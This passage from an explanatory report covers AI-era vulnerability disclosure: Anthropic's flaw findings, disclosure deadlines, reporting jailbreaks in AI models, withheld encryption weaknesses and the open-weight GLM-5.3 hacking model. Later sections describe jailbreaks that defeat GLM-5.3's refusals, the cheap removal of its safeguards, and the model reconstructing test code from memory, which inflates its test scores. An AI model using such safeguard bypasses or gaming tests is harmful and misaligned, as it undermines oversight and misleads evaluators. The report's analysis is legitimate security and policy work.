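VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker because Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity took the increase in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to 1,654 in November, as evidence that other people were finding the same flaws first. Garrity's September article had better evidence of independent rediscovery in the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

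Some of the other criticisms are well founded. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings were real, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer may never fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Claude also exaggerates how severe flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

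So a large part of the checking has moved from Anthropic to the maintainers. In October Anthropic set up a regular, free scanning service that maintainers of critical open-source projects can apply to use. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the findings go straight to the maintainers because the company did not have enough people to check them.

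### Is 90 days still the right delay?

A 90-day delay makes sense if few other people will find the flaw in that time, which used to be a fair assumption. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders would find and publish 5.7% of such a collection within a year. At a steady rate, this comes to about 1.4% in 90 days, not counting flaws that outsiders found but kept secret.

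AI has probably raised the rate of independent rediscovery a good deal. On CyberGym, an academic test of the ability to find flaws, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.3 shows that this ability is no longer confined to closed models. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery is becoming more common, but gives no figure. Garrity's 18 cases show that it happens, but not how often.

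The delay also assumes that attackers need time to turn knowledge of a flaw into an attack. Project Zero used to argue that its reports were hard to exploit because each usually described only one of the several flaws an attacker would need. It is now more pessimistic, and Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that defenders should assume it takes no time. But VulnCheck found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Some attacks go unnoticed, though, and attackers who can work quickly won't necessarily attack every flaw.

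Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days helps only if somebody writes a patch. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average can include only flaws they had patched. Several maintainers had told the company that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

AI may help repair flaws, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known line of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. The models often closed only some lines of attack, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Six difficult flaws are a small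 sample, and newer models may do better.

One response is to shorten the delay. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule and now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Flaws under active attack follow a separate Google policy. If a vendor releases a patch on day 85, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 115. But the new rule lengthens the delay for flaws patched early. If a vendor releases a patch on day 20, publication moves from day 50 to day 90 unless the vendor asks for an earlier date.

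Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadlines. For reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and keeps a 30-day wait between a patch and the publication of full details. Project Zero has abandoned that wait as pointless, because attackers can study the patch. Silvanovich also rejects different deadlines for different severities, because a minor flaw is just as easy for attackers to find. That is true, but a maintainer who has ten reports and time to fix three still has to choose which flaws to fix.

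Curl no longer delays disclosure of less serious flaws. According to Cornelißen, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October 2026, because it was receiving so many.

The other response is to keep a longer delay and spend the effort on repair. Vendors whom Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unpatched flaws. They added that companies might neglect worse flaws that carried no deadline, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero was partly persuaded and made the change gradual. For open-source software, investing in repair means paying people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with reports, and includes a suggested patch with its own reports when it can.

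The choice probably depends on who has to fix the flaw. A deadline gives a company like Apple a reason to move engineers onto a problem, and the results of Arora and colleagues suggest that such pressure works, but an overloaded volunteer has no one else to assign. Judging by Anthropic's first batch, a strict 30-day limit would mean publishing most flaws in volunteer-run projects before anyone had patched them. Anthropic partly avoids this by exempting findings that no person has reviewed. Those could turn out to be most of its reports, so the new deadlines may change less than they appear to.

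### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI models have flaws too. A user may find a way round a model's refusal training, called a jailbreak, or notice that a model repeats private details from its training data. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argued that arrangements for reporting such flaws lag far behind those for software. It proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

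The last proposal matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Someone who finds one usually has to report it to each company separately, and may need to find the right department. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, has a form for security bugs in the company's systems but directs jailbreaks and other safety problems to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* suggests that developers should tell one another about significant risks and remedies. That would help the developers, but not necessarily the smaller firms that build products on their models.

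Testers also have limited legal protection. In 2022 the United States Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people who do security research in good faith. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests a model for racial bias or dangerous medical advice. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted companies to promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules.

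Some companies pay for reports but restrict what testers can say about them. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat all of ChatGPT agent's safeguards on a set of biological and chemical questions. Testers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under such terms, the company learns about the flaw and decides what to tell everyone else.

A patch is also harder to define for a model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, following the custom in software. A company can quickly block the requests researchers used, but the memorised text stays in the weights, and somebody may find another way to extract it. Further training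 can make a failure rarer across many kinds of request, but it can also make the model worse at something else. The developer can rarely show that the flaw is gone, and can usually report only how often the model still fails tests for it.

This makes it hard to apply a deadline that depends on a fix. Project Zero's new rule avoids this problem by counting days regardless of whether the vendor considers the flaw fixed, and AI companies could adopt a similar rule. For a jailbreak that works on several models, the finder would have to notify all the developers before the count began.

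## The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced but did not describe

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. They reported them to the US government and told the public that they exist, but withheld almost everything else. A program's maker can repair a bug in it, but this mathematics has no single maker to notify, and the only remedy is for everyone to switch to different mathematics.

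The recommended remedy is to replace public-key cryptography, so the weaknesses presumably lie there. Two TETRA radios must hold the same secret key before they can talk. Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never been in contact agree on such a key, and lets them sign messages so that recipients can tell who sent them. Each computer has a private key and a public key that anyone may see. Working out the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse should take longer than any attacker can wait. In RSA, the first practical method, the private key comes from two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a huge number. The computer starts from a fixed point on a curve and applies an addition rule that many times, using shortcuts to do it quickly, and the point it reaches is the public key.

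Cryptographers trust these methods because decades of public attempts to break them have failed, not because anyone has proved them secure. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so NIST ran an open process to choose "post-quantum" replacements and released the first standards in 2024.

### From private reports to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which names no sources, reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and another federal body that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and some officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies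 complied.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The centre also saw no immediate threat.

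The price of bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns each coin, fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure address formats, according to a CoinDesk report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The timing suggests the owners were reacting to the news, but nobody has confirmed this.

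On 5 December, the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. The statement and the agencies' notices gave the public the following information.

| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Some cryptography that protects the internet has mathematical weaknesses | Which algorithms have them |
| The two companies found weaknesses separately, while testing unreleased models | The methods, and the exact dates of discovery |
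| There is no immediate threat to the public | How much an attack would cost |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and everyone should move to them | When, if ever, the details will come out |

### What readers worked out within hours

The NSA's guidance revealed more than the agencies' statement. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic software, analyzed it the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, whose names give their size in bits. That pointed to the 256-bit curves that protect most web connections not yet using post-quantum methods. The NSA did not list RSA among the things to look for. It also accepted a method that combines a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum algorithm, contrary to its earlier advice, apparently because many systems already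 support it. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack did not need a quantum computer.

Another security engineer, Ryan Hurst, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) pointed out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the list would have included them even without a new attack. This is a fair reason not to read much into the list, but it does not explain why the NSA accepted the combined method. The next day, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reported hearing from a reliable source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was "broken".

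Cryptographers call any algorithm broken if it is weaker than it should be. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would count as a break, but a machine performing a billion steps a second would still need about 40 trillion years to finish it. The public does not know how far the new attack reduces the number of steps.

Even without such clues, an announcement that a weakness exists is useful to a rival. Suppose a foreign laboratory thinks a search for a weakness has a one-in-twenty chance of success. The search is worth paying for only if the weakness is worth more than twenty times the cost of the search. If the announcement raises the chance to one in two, the weakness only has to be worth more than twice the cost. The laboratory also has reason to keep searching after a failed first attempt, because it knows there is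 something to find.

Some hints were already public before the December announcement. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had argued that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption, and Anthropic had already published some attacks of its own. The government could have repeated its old warnings about quantum computers without mentioning AI, but many organisations had still not acted on those warnings after more than a decade.

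### The attacks that Anthropic published in full

In July 2026 Anthropic published two papers on attacks that its model Claude Mythos had produced. One attack was against HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed this attack in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). It roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, so a version meant to withstand 2^128 steps would withstand only about 2^64. Doubling the key size could in theory repair this, but would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Green was most concerned that the model had produced the attack by combining well-known tools available to everybody, without any fundamentally new mathematics.

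The other paper improved an attack on a shortened version of AES. Full AES scrambles its input in at least ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure how much safety margin remains. Such an attack does not let anyone read messages protected by the full cipher.

On 30 November Anthropic published a third set of results, on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company first showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

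Publishing these results carried little risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the other two attacks could not harm a working system. It was also useful, since NIST was still considering HAWK for a future standard and could take the attack into account. The December weaknesses are in algorithms that people already use, so publishing them in the same detail would be far more dangerous.

### Replacing a standard takes years

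Replacing public-key cryptography is much slower than patching a program, because it means changing browsers, servers, payment terminals, satellites and the chips inside machines that may run for twenty years. Signatures are especially awkward to replace. A browser checks that a website is genuine by following a chain of signatures back to one of a few trusted organisations. Hurst explains that adding a new organisation with stronger signatures to the browser's list does not help while the browser still trusts the old one, because an attacker can go on forging the old one's signatures.

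Hurst illustrates how slowly this goes with DNSSEC, a system that protects internet addresses from forgery. US federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt it, and nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. A June 2026 order gives agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to convert their most valuable systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027. Under a 90-day rule like Project Zero's, the details would have come out years before most users were ready.

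Delaying publication by several years would not protect some data. The NSA says that adversaries already record encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. Upgrading does not protect messages the sender has already sent over a weak connection, so publishing the method in 2031 could still reveal a message from 2026. Most people need not worry that someone will read their shopping history in 2100, as SMBlog notes, but governments want to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

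### How long could the secret last?

The best argument for withholding the methods is that defenders can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works, while attackers need that information. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. An organisation that cannot replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first, and the public advice conflicted. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Valsorda recommended large RSA keys as a stopgap. Attackers can read Valsorda's analysis too, so officially withholding the names now gives rather little protection.

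Withholding the methods helps only until someone else finds them. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can. The joint statement does not say that they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, this is not quite independent rediscovery, but it is hardly more comforting, because there would be several to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models and enormous computing power, so their success is better evidence of what another leading laboratory could do than of what a criminal gang could do.

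OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. Schneier expects this to help for a few months, until open-weight models catch up. Raschka's estimate of the gap between open and closed models supports that timeline, though it compares released models, and the companies made their discoveries with unreleased ones. Even if open-weight models took two years to reach the same ability, they would do so before the government's 2030 deadline.

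### Taking the discovery on trust

Outsiders could check the HAWK attack because HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's code broke it in a few hours. For the December weaknesses, the public has only statements from the companies and the agencies. The companies benefit commercially from seeming capable, and the British agency's confirmation is not fully independent because the NSA had briefed it.

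Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how poorly this served people who wanted reliable advice. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy. The NSA became the most useful technical source, although many cryptographers distrust it. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did know, its silence deprived everyone of years in which they could have migrated calmly.

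The companies could make their claim easier to check without publishing the attack. Anthropic could publish a hash commitment to its findings, as it does for software flaws, but this would not show that the attack works. A company could show that the attack works by solving a public challenge problem that known methods cannot solve, but the choice of problem would confirm which algorithm was weak.

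### Goldwasser's defence of open research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports giving defenders time before discoveries become public. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes disclosing a discovery cautiously from slowing the research that produces it. Cryptography is strong largely because people have openly attacked it for decades, and stopping legitimate research in a few laboratories would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in the field.

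Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, but they are also strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions, those safeguards will also hinder academics who want to test a standard. Caution about disclosure can also slow research, because cryptographers cannot build on results they have not seen.

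The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new and cryptographers have studied them less. The companies say the December weaknesses do not affect these algorithms, but only continued attempts to break them can show whether they have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic's lattice papers let outsiders take part in that work.

### Differential cryptanalysis, a secret that lasted sixteen years

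The NSA had helped keep a discovery of this kind secret before. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which AES later replaced. By 1974 IBM's designers had found a powerful attack, now known as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. In a real cipher, some differences turn up much more often than others, and these patterns reveal parts of the key.

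IBM chose the lookup tables in DES to resist the attack. The NSA, which apparently already knew of the attack, asked IBM to keep it secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would have lost an advantage as a result.

The technique stayed secret until 1990, when the Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it after finding it independently. DES resisted it well, and their best attack on DES needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. They needed only a few thousand chosen messages to break the eight-round version of FEAL, a cipher that Japanese researchers had published in 1987. FEAL's designers had no way to learn about the danger from IBM or the NSA.

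Secrecy therefore protected users of DES but left users of other ciphers exposed. It also added to a suspicion that the NSA had planted a backdoor in the lookup tables, which outsiders could not dispel until the attack became public. Keeping the attack secret was in one respect easier to justify than keeping the 2026 weaknesses secret, because DES was designed to resist the attack. The secret also lasted far longer than Anthropic and OpenAI can expect theirs to last, since few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s and they had no AI models to help them.

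In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed fewer messages to break DES. The designers, who had worked in secret, had apparently not protected the cipher against it.

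## GLM-5.3: publishing the weights of a model that finds security flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released the others in May, August and November, ending with the full model, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI watched for misuse over those nine months, then reported that it had seen no strong evidence of any. By then two master's students had rebuilt the full model. Fairly little was at stake, because people could already write fake news and fake reviews by hand.

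On 14 August 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model that can break into computers, and promised to publish its weights.

### A delay of eleven days

According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. All the improvement came from post-training, and the model's ability to attack software grew faster than Z.ai expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, so the growth was partly deliberate.

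Z.ai published scores on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, and on two tests of exploiting them. ExploitBench supplies 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each step towards a working attack. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 attack-writing tasks a model finishes within a time limit.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks in six hours |
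|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

On its page, Z.ai attributes the scores in the fifth row to Fable 5, which anyone can use. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute them to Mythos 5, a version that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

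All eight models on Z.ai's page scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, so that test hardly distinguishes them any more. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of the other open-weight models and well behind the best closed ones.

Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after testing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. Selected partners got access first, as in Project Glasswing, but Z.ai planned to release the model to everyone else soon after. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

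The partners included researchers at two Chinese universities and several security firms. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that the tests found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. It describes more than 1,000 of them as medium to high risk, while Axios describes a similar number as high or critical.

The weights came out on 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence is close to the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter software with few restrictions. That release date makes the delay eleven days, though *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation. Even two weeks is less than half the shortest deadline Project Zero plans to give the maker of a single flawed program. The partners had time to try the model, but most of the people responsible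 for those 269 projects probably did not have time to write and distribute patches.

### What outside testers found

In a critical report that Anthropic published on 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. Vonk (2026) gives results from two tests in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack on a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

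The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic took the rise from zero on the second test as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, but four successes in 100 tasks are weak evidence for that. In a less formal but more striking trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

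Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent figures are useful. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, gives Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench. That is close to the 54.4% Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3, though the two testers used different set-ups. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 itself in September and found no open-weight model more capable at cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

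The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to show this kind of progress, in December 2025.

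Irregular also found a reason to discount some test scores. It hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model had reconstructed parts of the original code from memory, which can reveal the changes Irregular made. Closed models do this too, so it affects comparisons between models less than claims about what any of them could do with unfamiliar code. Memory can't explain the results of the browser trial, because nobody had reported those flaws.

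So far the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of ability. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. Blanco (2026) summarises his argument in *GLM-5.3*. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but six weeks is a short time to discover an attack, investigate it and identify the model used. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on her own servers leaves no record with Z.ai. Closed-model companies can search their customers' accounts for misuse, so their models may appear in more incident reports for that reason alone.

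### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Before GLM-5.3 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

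The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen required a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required about ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

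The second set used simulated computer networks. In one, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even then. AISI put less weight on these results because it had only a few networks.

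AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The actual lag may have been a little smaller than this, because the testers did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
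|---|---|---|
| One full run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One full run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The network prices are for runs of equal length, but a cheaper run isn't better value if it fails halfway. The short tasks make a fairer comparison because both models solved them every time. On those tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. The savings could let an attacker try many more targets, and would help a volunteer checking her own code just as much.

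CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 roughly agrees with AISI's. CAISI rated the model's cyber abilities on par with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall abilities on par with those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Open-weight developers had apparently come closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work.

A joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave less alarming results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far less capable than the best closed models. On ExploitBench, the most capable closed models took complete control of the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. In The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed every step in one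 of its ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and had been deliberately given a way in.

These findings are compatible, because a lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. An open-weight model that trailed by five months in July matched only models from before those jumps, so it was still far behind. AISI warned that it could not tell from its figures whether open-weight models would make the same jump. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 largely did so within five months of Mythos Preview.

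Other measures give a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The difference between five months and seven matters little for planning, because both are much shorter than the time governments expect to need to replace old encryption and too short for many volunteer projects to clear their backlog of reported flaws.

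### Marginal risk, and compared with what

People who defend open releases often ask what an attacker can do with the new model that she could not do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this question into a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask researchers to name a specific threat, then establish how serious it already is when attackers have only closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines, and how well existing defences cope with it. Only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the open model adds, counts against the release, and researchers should also consider how easily defenders could adapt to it. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found the evidence too thin to establish the marginal risk in most cases.

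OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed and open models. Both comparisons favoured release, because the altered model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open-weight models could already do.

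The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on which models an attacker could already use. GLM-5.3 was weaker than the best closed models, which suggests a small marginal risk, but only for attackers who can get those models' help. In August 2026 a criminal could not sign up for Mythos 5, and the public version had safeguards she would have had to defeat. Her realistic alternatives were other open-weight models, and GLM-5.3 was much better than those. By Z.ai's own figures, it raised the best ExploitBench score among the open-weight models the company tested from 32.2% to 54.4%. A government agency that already had a comparable model would have gained much less.

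The marginal risk also depends on timing. If another company would have released an equally capable open-weight model in December, Z.ai's release brought the danger forward by about four months, and the marginal risk is whatever attackers did in those months that they couldn't have done otherwise. That may still be a lot, because by early November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and a delay is most valuable while such a backlog is shrinking.

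The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. Kimi K3 raised the open-weight score on ExploitBench by about eight percentage points over GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 added another 22 a few weeks later. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it never has to justify the full rise of about 30 points. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' framework doesn't require developers to use such a narrow comparison, but this comparison is the easiest to make.

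Benefits should be counted the same way. Members of Project Glasswing already had Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 gave them little. A small security team without that access gained roughly what the criminal gained.

### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

Z.ai described several protections for GLM-5.3. Software screens risky requests and monitors the model's work, training teaches the model to refuse malicious tasks, and the most sensitive security functions are reserved for verified users. The screening, monitoring and user verification work only on Z.ai's own servers, so a downloaded copy keeps just the refusal training, which its user can alter. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release.

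GLM-5.3's refusal training was weak even when unaltered. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The model also refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. CAISI had seen a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of attack in the language of a programming exercise.

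A better-trained model might have refused more often, but the protection would still have been temporary. Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that altered copies were already circulating online by the end of September. Most criminals therefore don't need the skill to alter a model.

AISI points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models, at one point showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. That count probably includes many repeated and automated downloads, but the site also listed 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. If Z.ai deleted its page, these copies would remain, and Z.ai could not disable them.

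The hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 may keep out teenagers with a gaming computer, but it would hardly stop an organised gang. The model has 753 billion weights, which fill about 753 gigabytes when stored in one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least ten, which cost about $250,000 at early-2025 prices. Renting the chips or using a compressed copy costs far less, and Z.ai has also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

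### Safeguards that might survive release

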